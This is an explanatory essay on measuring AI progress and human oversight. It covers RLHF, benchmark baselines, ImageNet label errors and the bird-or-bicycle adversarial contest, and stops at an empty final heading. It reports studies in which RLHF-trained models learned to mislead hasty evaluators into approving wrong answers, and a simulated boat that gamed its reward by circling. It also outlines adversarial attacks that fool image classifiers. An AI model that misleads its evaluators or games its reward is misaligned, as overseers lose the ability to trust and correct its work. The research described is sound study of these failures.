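# Measuring AI progress from AlexNet to 2026, and when people can no longer check the work

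## What is measured, and what it means for people to oversee an AI system

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence means setting AI systems tasks that somebody or something can mark, then comparing their scores from year to year and with people's scores. Researchers did this long before 2012, but scores began to climb fast that year, when a neural network named AlexNet won a contest in labelling photographs. *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (Ngo, 2023) traces the climb through images, games, language and science. Human oversight means people judging an AI system's work well enough, and soon enough, to correct or stop it. Measurement and oversight both become difficult once a system's work is better than a person's, because it is no longer obvious that a person can mark it.

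### Training from examples, rewards and ratings

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To train one from examples, engineers feed in, for example, a photograph that a person has labelled "dog". The network gives a score to each possible label. A training program works out how far those scores are from the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next photograph, millions of times over. Language models begin training the same way, but no one has to label the examples, because the network predicts the next word of a passage and the passage shows which word came next.

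This mostly yields imitation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network from rewards, can go further. In an Atari game, for instance, the network acts, the game returns points, and the training program makes the actions that led to more points more likely. This works even if nobody knows how to play well, but someone has to write a scoring rule that captures what they want, and that is easy to get wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists a case from 2016 in which a simulated boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly, because that earned reward.

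For a good summary or a sensible piece of advice there is no scoring rule to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put human judgement in its place. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a game, and picked the better clip of each pair, usually within three to five seconds. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a total predicted reward *R*, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

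$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to increase the predicted reward, as it would a game score. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which most people can recognise even if they can't do one or write an equation for it.

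Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for raters who all err in the same direction, for example by preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model learns that preference along with the others, and training then pushes the system to satisfy it.

Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Wen and colleagues tested what it does when the raters are in a hurry. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the output, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the share of correct output barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers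 before the training and 65.1% after it; for programs the rise was 18.3 points. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and for programs the training reward was passing the two simplest tests, an artificial stand-in for a hasty rater. So the study is good evidence that RLHF can make people accept more wrong output, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in the systems people use in 2026. It does show that this kind of training depends on people who can judge the output, because otherwise the system learns to produce whatever they will approve, whether or not it is correct.

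### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GLUE, for example, combines results on a set of English-language tasks into a single score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that systems surpassed "non-expert humans" on GLUE a little over a year after its release, and introduces a harder successor.

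Those systems passed a human baseline, which is the score that a specified group of people reached on the benchmark under specified conditions. "Superhuman" should mean more than that. In the strict sense, a superhuman system does better than the best people on a named task under a named measure, with no claim about any other task. But usage varies, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks "compared to which humans?" A popular scale from researchers at Google DeepMind grades systems by the share of people they outperform, from "competent" (50%) through "expert" (90%) and "virtuoso" (99%) to "superhuman" (100%). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, in the top grade. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the same scale but puts AlphaGo one grade lower.

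The time limit matters as much as the people. Suppose a program solves 80 out of 100 chess puzzles, and people solve these numbers (all invented):

| | One minute per puzzle | One hour per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15 | 30 |
| Strong club player | 55 | 85 |
| Best player in the world | 75 | 97 |

The program is superhuman at a minute per puzzle. At an hour, the same program loses to a club player but still easily beats a novice. A company that had tested only novices could therefore announce that it had beaten "humans" at either time limit.

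GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, does something similar with real people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with a doctorate in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour spent on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, above one group and below the other. By 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, which prints the 65% and the 34% beside it. But those human scores belong to the full set, and Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the makers kept because both of their expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. Experts would presumably do a good deal better than 65% on questions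 picked that way. (The same caution applies to GPT-4's 39%, which *Sanity Checks* reports in its description of the subset.)

IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, so nobody had to estimate a human baseline. Language benchmarks have mostly relied on hired workers to set one. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the baselines behind SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat people on six of ten tasks. For most of the tasks, people answered a sample of 100 questions, while the systems answered the whole test. On one task the workers earned $3.60 an hour. On another, which had only two possible answers, the official human error rate was 18.2%, and it is hard to believe that people can't do better.

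Recent human baselines are better, but they still measure different things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling, under the same conditions as the machine. Comparing a system's score with theirs shows where it ranks among people in general. For *TasteVal*, a test of skill at designing AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best attempt on each. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. On this evidence, the model is ahead of the best of roughly three good researchers per task, but we don't know whether it is ahead of the best in the world.

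Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to help design and interpret the experiments. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents (language models that act over many steps with tools), allowed AI help. Two people per task worked with an AI coding assistant to a soft limit of four hours, and the AI being tested did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. This compares AI with a person using AI, rather than a person working alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests of AI models, accordingly has evaluators state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under.

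### Who or what supplies the right answer

Every score also presupposes a ground truth, meaning whatever the scorer takes as the right answer. The kinds differ enormously in price.

Labels from ordinary people are cheap individually. Declerck and colleagues report that workers for a well-known reading test spent about a minute per question at $10.50 an hour, or some 18 cents an answer. The cost adds up over many labels, and many of the practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) gave the expense of human annotation as a reason for doing less of it. Labels can also be wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a benchmark question about whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, even though the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

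Game results cost next to nothing. The rules settle who won, and a computer can play and score games against itself all night.

Expert verdicts are expensive. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience $200 for each task they finished, with up to five hours allowed. That was the rate for doing the tasks, but people to mark them would have to be hired from the same pool of experts. Wen and colleagues consider panels of experts without time limits too expensive for large-scale training. Experts are also fallible. They scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified afterwards.

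A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean. Running the checker takes little effort, but writing a proof in enough detail for it has traditionally been slow, skilled work. A person also still has to confirm that the formal statement being proved is the one mathematicians meant.

Answers can also be checked against later events in the world, but the event has to happen before anyone can score the answer. *SciPredict* (2026) compares language models with human experts (74.4% of them with doctorates) at predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, which somebody had to run. In *TasteVal*, each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a specialised processor, and the score depends on how well the resulting system performs. Jaffe and Sherburn contrast this with an earlier benchmark that scores research judgement by agreement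 with experts' preferences.

When the answer key consists of people's opinions, a superhuman system loses marks wherever it is right and the people are wrong, so its score can't fully reflect that it has overtaken them. Game results, proof checkers and experiments don't have this limit. A person can learn from them that a system is better without being able to say why.

### Oversight, and how it fails

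The European Union's AI Act contains a legal definition of oversight, of sorts. Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page with the text as of 27 July 2026, requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing them must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control where the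 law considers this requirement disproportionate.

Engineers can build a stop button, but knowing when to press it is harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the Act doesn't specify well how much the overseers need to understand.

People can lack that understanding for two reasons. The first is failure by difficulty, where people cannot tell good work from bad even when given time. A patient with a full recording of her operation and a month to study it might still not know whether the stitching was good. The second is failure by volume, where people could judge each piece of work, but there is too much of it or it comes too fast. A restaurant inspector can judge any kitchen in a morning, but if he has 900 of them, most go unseen. Hiring more inspectors would solve that problem. Showing the recording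 to more patients would not help the first patient, who needs another surgeon to review it or figures on how former patients fared.

It isn't always obvious whether reviewers fail because the work is too difficult or because they have too little time to check it. On the reading task that Wen and colleagues studied, evaluators were largely short of time, although their confidence in wrong answers makes difficulty look like the cause. The questions were within human reach, since the answer key came from other people, three to five per question, who read the same passages without a time limit. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They are arguing for a remedy of their own, but their concern about volume is sound, because a system that works many times faster than its reviewer produces more than the reviewer can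 check, even if every page is easy.

Both failures leave some room for hope, because checking can be easier than doing. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a person can check a completed one in a couple of minutes by seeing whether each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The checker need not be able to solve the puzzle. If most work were like this, people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves, which is the aim of the methods called scalable oversight. Researchers dispute how much work is like this, and have run experiments with weak judges and strong models to find out.

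There are two questions to ask about each capability, from naming a bird in a photograph to running a shop: what supplied the right answer, and could people still have checked the result themselves in the time they had? If they could not, it matters a great deal whether the work was too hard for them or there was too much of it, and how soon they will also be unable to check work that people depend on.

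## ImageNet and the human score that machines passed in 2015

In 2015 a program made fewer mistakes than a practised person on the best-known test of naming what is in a photograph. The test was part of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. Its organisers describe it in a paper of the same name (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes, then ran them on 100,000 or more new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. From 2012 the classes included 120 breeds of dog, whereas an older contest had used only 20 classes, one of which was "dog".

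For each photograph a program submitted five guesses, and it scored a hit if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs on which all five missed:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

*N* is the number of photographs, and *d* is 0 if guess *j* on photograph *i* matches the label and 1 if it doesn't, so one matching guess out of five brings the minimum to 0. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The program gets five guesses because a photograph can show several things while the label names only one. For example, the program may well be right that a photograph labeled "computer mouse" shows a desk.

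To label the photographs, the organisers first entered the name of each class into image search engines, along with synonyms and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then looked at the results beside a definition of the class and marked the pictures that contained it. They accepted or rejected one suggested class at a time and never had to choose among all 1,000. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample, which showed how much agreement each class needed; "Burmese cat", for example, takes more votes than "cat". The organisers later checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand and found five errors, which would make the labels 99.7% accurate.

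The winning entry's error rate fell every year. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' results, and the 2015 figure comes from *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
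| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |

The organisers changed some of the classes in 2011 and again in 2012, so the early rows come from slightly different tests. The changes don't explain AlexNet's jump, because the runner-up in 2012 was tested on the same photographs and had an error rate of 26.2%.

### What AlexNet did differently

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design vision systems by hand. Programmers wrote procedures that summarised properties of each patch of a picture, such as the directions of its edges, and only the last stage learned from labelled examples. The runner-up in 2012 averaged several such classifiers, while AlexNet learned every stage, starting from the raw pixels.

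AlexNet's first five layers were convolution layers. A convolution layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a kernel, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The total is large where the patch resembles the kernel's pattern. The first layer had 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. That makes 363 numbers per kernel and 34,848 for all 96, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel value in the picture would need 150,528. The layer needs fewer numbers because it uses the same kernels everywhere, which also means that a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it in the others. Training adjusted the kernels' numbers, without anyone designing them by hand, until many kernels responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour.

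The network had 60 million parameters, too many for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of the team's graphics processors. These are chips made for video games, and they do many multiplications at once. The team split the network across two processors and trained it for five to six days, about 90 passes through the photographs. They also sped up learning by having each unit output max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A smaller trial network reached the same training error six times as fast with this function as with the usual S-shaped one.

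A network of that size can memorise photographs instead of learning what they have in common. To prevent this, the team cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels at random from pictures of 256 by 256 and mirrored them. This gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 variants of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units being active.

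One such network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging five brought it to 16.4%, and adding two more first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures brought it to 15.3%. A single network therefore accounts for 8.0 of the 10.9 points by which AlexNet beat the runner-up. Researchers had already trained networks with several layers in the 1980s, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that those networks lacked labelled data and computing power. Most of the teams that entered in 2013 also used convolutional networks.

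### Where the 5.1% came from

The human score that machines passed in 2015 was one person's top-5 error of 5.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators learn the classes and practise on a few hundred photographs. The better annotator then labelled 1,500 test photographs and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 6.8% wrong on the same photographs. The other annotator labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

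People without practice do worse still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, though these figures are rough because the five were staff and friends. Machines passed the median beginner in 2012, the weaker trained annotator in 2013 (by 0.3 percentage points) and the stronger one in 2015.

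The human sample was also small. An error of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs is about 77 mistakes, and chance alone puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The best single network of 2015 had an error of 4.49%, which is inside that range. The winning entry's 3.57% is outside it, so that system probably was better than this annotator at this task. That doesn't show it was superhuman in the strict sense. AI Impacts points out that labelling ImageNet is not a popular activity, so nobody knows what a talented person with long training would score. A dog-show judge labelling the breeds and an ornithologist labelling the birds would presumably have made fewer mistakes than one computer scientist labelling all 1,000 classes. The comparison also covers only ordinary photographs from the web, not images chosen to make a program fail.

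### Six thousand wrong labels

Both the annotator and the programs lost a mark whenever they disagreed with the label. This scoring is fair if the labels are right. The organisers' own check suggested that nearly all of them were, but later checks found many more errors.

Researchers today mostly compare systems by top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs on which the single best guess matches the label. When a photograph shows several objects, a program can correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick out the main object in such photographs, and in nearly a third of them people chose a different object from the one on the label. Programs still predicted the label far more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. Evidently they had learned which object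 ImageNet tends to name, which is of no use outside ImageNet.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the validation set, the 50,000 photographs with published labels that researchers usually test on. Five people assessed each proposed label. In the end, 46,837 photographs had a total of 57,553 labels, and the other 3,163 had none. The paper also introduced a fairer measure, which counts a guess as right if it matches any valid label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) brought in expert labellers and merged overlapping classes.

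In August 2026 Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published the most thorough attempt so far, which they call ReImageNet. Seven annotators, whom the team trained itself, worked through related classes together. Before labelling anything, they looked at what each class really contained and wrote a definition to match. The class "ear, spike", for instance, is meant for ears of grain in general, but nearly all of its pictures show maize. Annotators then drew a box around each object that stands out at first sight. They found that 33.3% of the photographs have more than one valid label, and that about 12% of the old labels are wrong:

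| Verdict on the photograph | Photographs | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the old label is a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, and the old one is not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |
| All photographs with a wrong old label | 6,036 | 12.1% |

When photographs with no valid class are left out, a network called EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the old labels and EfficientNet-L2, in second place, scores 89.8%. The 1.5-point gap is about 730 photographs, but 4,150 of the photographs in the comparison have wrong labels. With the new labels, those two systems stay in first and second place, but EfficientNetV2 drops from third to fifth, below two versions of SigLIP 2, a network that learned from pictures with captions. Differences of a point or two on the old labels are therefore weak evidence that one system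 sees better than another.

A 2014 check found ImageNet's labels 99.7% accurate, while a 2026 check found them 88% accurate. The two checks used different photographs, but how annotators were asked about them probably matters more. If you show people a photograph of a snake, give them a short definition and ask whether it is a Saharan horned viper, they will tend to say yes to any snake that looks about right, whereas ReImageNet's annotators had to work out what the snake was.

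The new figures aren't final either. The 33.3% share of images with several labels depends on how thoroughly annotators look, and earlier efforts put it between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues at first asked for every visible object, but gave that up when annotators began zooming in on socks a few dozen pixels wide. The annotators, who are not wildlife experts, are still going over the labels a second time, though the team expects only minor changes.

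### Language models and specialised networks on the new labels

Correcting the labels raises the scores of multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, much more than those of networks trained on ImageNet. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested both kinds on an earlier batch of the new labels, covering 31,250 photographs from 625 classes. They left out most wild animals as too hard to label. EVA-02, a supervised network (here, one trained on ImageNet's own labelled pictures), scored 90.1% on the old labels and 90.0% on the new. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, which narrowed the gap from 13.7 points to 7.7.

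These are top-1 scores, so they can't be compared with the 3.57% top-5 error of 2015. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from the 4.3% of photographs with no valid class, on which Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct. But ReImageNet leaves those photographs out, and the language models it tests still gain 5 to 6 points.

EVA-02's score stayed steady even though many of its individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Of the 31,250 photographs, 2,972 have at least one valid label but had a wrong one before. By calculation from the published percentages, EVA-02 gave the old, wrong label on about 1,800 of these, or 61%, and a correct one on about 840. GPT-4o gave the wrong label on about 1,130 and a correct one on about as many. On the photographs whose old label was right, EVA-02 scored about 96% and GPT-4o about 86%.

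EVA-02 probably learned those wrong answers from its training pictures, which came from the same process as the test pictures and so contain the same mistakes. Nearly all the test pictures in the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. If the training pictures are similar, a network trained on them learns to call a pet ferret a black-footed ferret, and is marked correct under the old labels. A model that learned about ferrets from other data, and so doesn't give that label, is marked wrong. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, falls between EVA-02 and GPT-4o on the mislabelled photographs that have a single valid label, which fits this explanation.

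Another possible explanation is that the annotators could see suggestions from a model of the same general type as SigLIP while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards such models. This is less of a concern for GPT-4o in the March figures, since its answers were not among the suggestions. In the second pass over ReImageNet, the annotators do see answers from multimodal language models, so some of newer language models' gain there could come from related models having influenced the labels.

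Those newer models include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. Volkov and colleagues tested them on the full 1,000 classes:

| System | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where the old label was wrong and one label is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

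GPT-5.4 scored lower here than GPT-4o did in March, but on a different test. GPT-4o scored 76.4% with prompts that listed all 1,000 classes. GPT-5.4 had to describe the picture freely, and a separate program then matched its description to the nearest class name. GPT-4o scored 70.9% on the old labels when tested that way on an easier set of classes. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o at recognising things, or that it is much better. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4.

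A language model's ImageNet score means very little without details of the question format, which can matter more than the choice of model. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o picked the old label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random classes, and 90.7% of the time when they were classes easily confused with it. When it had to choose from all 1,000 classes, it picked the old label 74.7% of the time. The order of the pictures also matters. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o photographs in batches of ten, it matched the old labels 75.8% of the time with the classes mixed and 86.0% of the time when all ten pictures came from one class, because it tended to give them all the same name.

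EVA-02's lead on whole photographs also depends on the rest of the scene. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each object to its bounding box, producing 96,051 small pictures, EVA-02's score fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Gemma 4's fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, leaving it slightly ahead. Many of the objects are tiny, and a person would struggle with some too.

### When the labels are less accurate than the system

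Kisel and colleagues also rechecked about 1,500 photographs where the original label had been wrong and GPT-4o disagreed with their first correction. For each photograph, annotators saw up to four answers in random order, without knowing their sources: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original label and the team's first correction. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to the existing labels, in 52.6% of the cases with one label and 49.5% of those with several. The team's first correction was entirely wrong in about half of the single-label cases.

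Counting every disagreement on these photographs as GPT-4o's mistake would have been wrong about as often as it was right. They are the hardest photographs in the set, so the result doesn't show that trained annotators are wrong half the time in general. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o is a reliable judge, because in most of the remaining cases the annotators kept only their own label.

Wrong labels can put the worse of two systems ahead. For example, two systems might be tested on 100 photographs, 12 of which have wrong labels (the rest of the numbers are invented). System A names 98 correctly, including all 12 with wrong labels, but those 12 answers are marked wrong, so it scores 86. System B names 87 correctly, including 3 of the 12, but it repeats the labellers' mistake on the other 9, so it scores 93. Anyone who saw only the scores would choose system B. Training systems to raise this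 score would teach them the labellers' mistakes, much as RLHF teaches models the mistakes of hasty raters.

Given ReImageNet's corrections, a system that always named an object really in the picture could score at most about 91.4% on ImageNet's original labels, leaving out photographs with no valid class. EVA-02 scores 91.3%. It missed some of the photographs with right labels and made up the difference by matching wrong labels on others. Above that ceiling, a system can only raise its score on the original labels by repeating more of their mistakes.

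Kisel and colleagues tested AI systems on 159 photographs from four classes in the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled. The original labels matched the expert's on 70% of the photographs. GPT-4o matched the expert on 84% when it chose from the full list of classes, whereas it had scored 64% against the original labels. The larger version of SigLIP 2 matched the expert on 92%. The sample is small and comes from classes that researchers already knew were badly labelled, but on these photographs both systems were more accurate than the people who had supplied the original labels.

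People can still check most of this work. Anyone can see at a glance that one photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Errors like this survived because there were far too many pictures to check carefully. But non-experts struggle to tell one desert snake from another, however long they look. When the annotators checked a photograph labeled as a Saharan horned viper, they ran a reverse image search, traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder".

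## The bird-or-bicycle contest and why simple recognition is still unreliable

ImageNet scores are averages over ordinary photographs, so a system can score very well and still fail on a picture chosen to confuse it. In 2018 researchers at Google and OpenAI proposed a contest about such failures. A program had to tell birds from bicycles, and it lost if it made one confident mistake. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the contest used this task because people find it very easy, but every known machine-learning method struggled with it once an opponent could pick the pictures.

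Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input chosen to make a system err on something a person would find easy. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways to make one, including altering the pixels slightly, rotating or shifting the picture, and trying many pictures until one fools the system. Most earlier research allowed only small changes to labelled photographs, so that researchers could assume the labels still applied. The contest allowed any picture of a bird or a bicycle.

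### The rules and the warm-up

A defender's program could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. On a private set of ordinary pictures, it could abstain on at most 20% and had to get the rest right. On attackers' pictures, it could abstain without limit. Attackers received the program's code and trained parameters, and could submit any kind of picture, including photographs, composites and 3D renderings. A picture counted only if at least three people judged it and all were certain that it showed a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, be in full view and fill at least half the picture. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half of the prize money.

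The judges' opinion is the ground truth, but when people agree unanimously on this task, they are almost never wrong. Letting a program abstain also helps with oversight, because it can pass the picture to a person. If it abstained on one picture in five and was always right about the others, people would have a fifth as much to check, which would do much to prevent failure by volume. But a program that is confidently wrong doesn't abstain, so its mistake isn't passed to a person.

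Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The simplest tried many rotations and shifts of each picture and kept one that fooled the program. SPSA made small random changes to the pixels, measured how the program's confidence changed, and worked out which small changes would most mislead the program. The boundary attack, which needed only the program's answers, started from a picture the program got wrong and changed it step by step towards an ordinary one, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers.

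The leaderboard gave each program's accuracy after it had abstained on 20% of the pictures. "Everyday damage" in the table means common faults such as blur and noise.

| Program | Ordinary pictures | Everyday damage | Rotated or shifted | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra pictures (October 2018) | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
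| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions of ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner, classified ordinary pictures of birds and bicycles almost perfectly but misclassified more than 90% of the pictures produced by the last two attacks.

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, who submitted the last entry, claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organisers said they were checking the claim and preparing to launch the main contest. They apparently never launched it, since their public notice still describes the warm-up as under way.

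A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a program would withstand a person who can submit any picture of a bird. Brown and colleagues wrote a deliberately worthless defence to show this. It added random noise to each picture and rounded the program's confidence to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the line that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding removed the small changes in confidence that SPSA measures. Both attacks failed, although the program was no better at recognising anything. So nobody knows whether the best program of 2019 would have lasted 90 days, and the contest has no result for the systems of 2026 either.

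### How reliable is 99%?

If a system makes each decision correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it makes *n* decisions without any error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^{\,n}$$

At 99% accuracy, the chance of making 100 decisions without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error reaches about 50% after 69 decisions.

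| Accuracy per decision | 100 decisions without error | 1,000 decisions without error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

(An agent's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% one partly for this reason: a longer task has more steps to get wrong.)

It is also hard to show that a system is this reliable. To be 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 99.99%, you would need it to classify about 30,000 test pictures in a row without an error. ImageNet has enough pictures, but so many of its old labels are wrong that nearly all the errors counted against such a system would be labelling mistakes. This is a good reason for the contest to require unanimous judges and obvious pictures.

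Real errors are not independent, though. A car's camera that misreads one damaged road sign will probably misread it every morning, while a car on another route never passes it. The calculation does not apply at all when there is an attacker. If someone finds a picture that a program gets wrong and keeps submitting it, the program will fail every time, even if it is right about 99.99% of ordinary pictures. Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs in much the same way.

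### Why accurate networks have such errors

Training lowers a network's average error on its training pictures, but it doesn't directly reduce errors on pictures unlike those. An attacker can search for ones the network gets wrong, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to find.

One explanation is geometrical. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values in a photograph by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "bird" if the total is positive. Let every weight be either 1 or −1 (real weights vary). An attacker now changes every pixel value by a single brightness level out of 255, down where the weight is 1 and up where it is −1. Each change lowers the total by 1, so together they lower it by 150,528. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about

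$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

The aimed change therefore has 388 times the effect of the random one, though a person can see neither. A deep network consists of many such sums joined by simple functions like AlexNet's max(0, *x*), and for small changes it behaves much like a single sum. This would explain why a network can stay accurate under ordinary noise and still fail badly under SPSA.

Another explanation is that the network has learned to use patterns that people don't notice, such as faint textures, because any pattern that predicts the label helps lower the training error. If most bicycle photographs share such a texture, the network can use it to recognize bicycles, and an attacker can add it faintly to a photograph of a bird. On this view, the network is working correctly, using a real pattern in photographs that means nothing to people. The two explanations are compatible,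 since the effects of a faint texture add up over many pixels.

The remaining explanation is that the networks were trained on too little data. The leaderboard allows a rough test of this, because it includes one ResNet trained on ImageNet's large and varied collection and another trained on the contest's extra pictures. On rotated or shifted pictures, the ImageNet network scored 92.2% and the other scored 49.5%. Both scored below 3% on pictures altered by the SPSA attack. More varied data seems to fix some of these errors but not others, although the two networks may have differed in other ways.

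Adversarial training, the method behind the two best entries, did work against SPSA. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture with its correct label. This supplies the kind of data that was missing. The method takes a lot of computation, and it protects best against the kind of change used in training.

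### Clocks that models can't read

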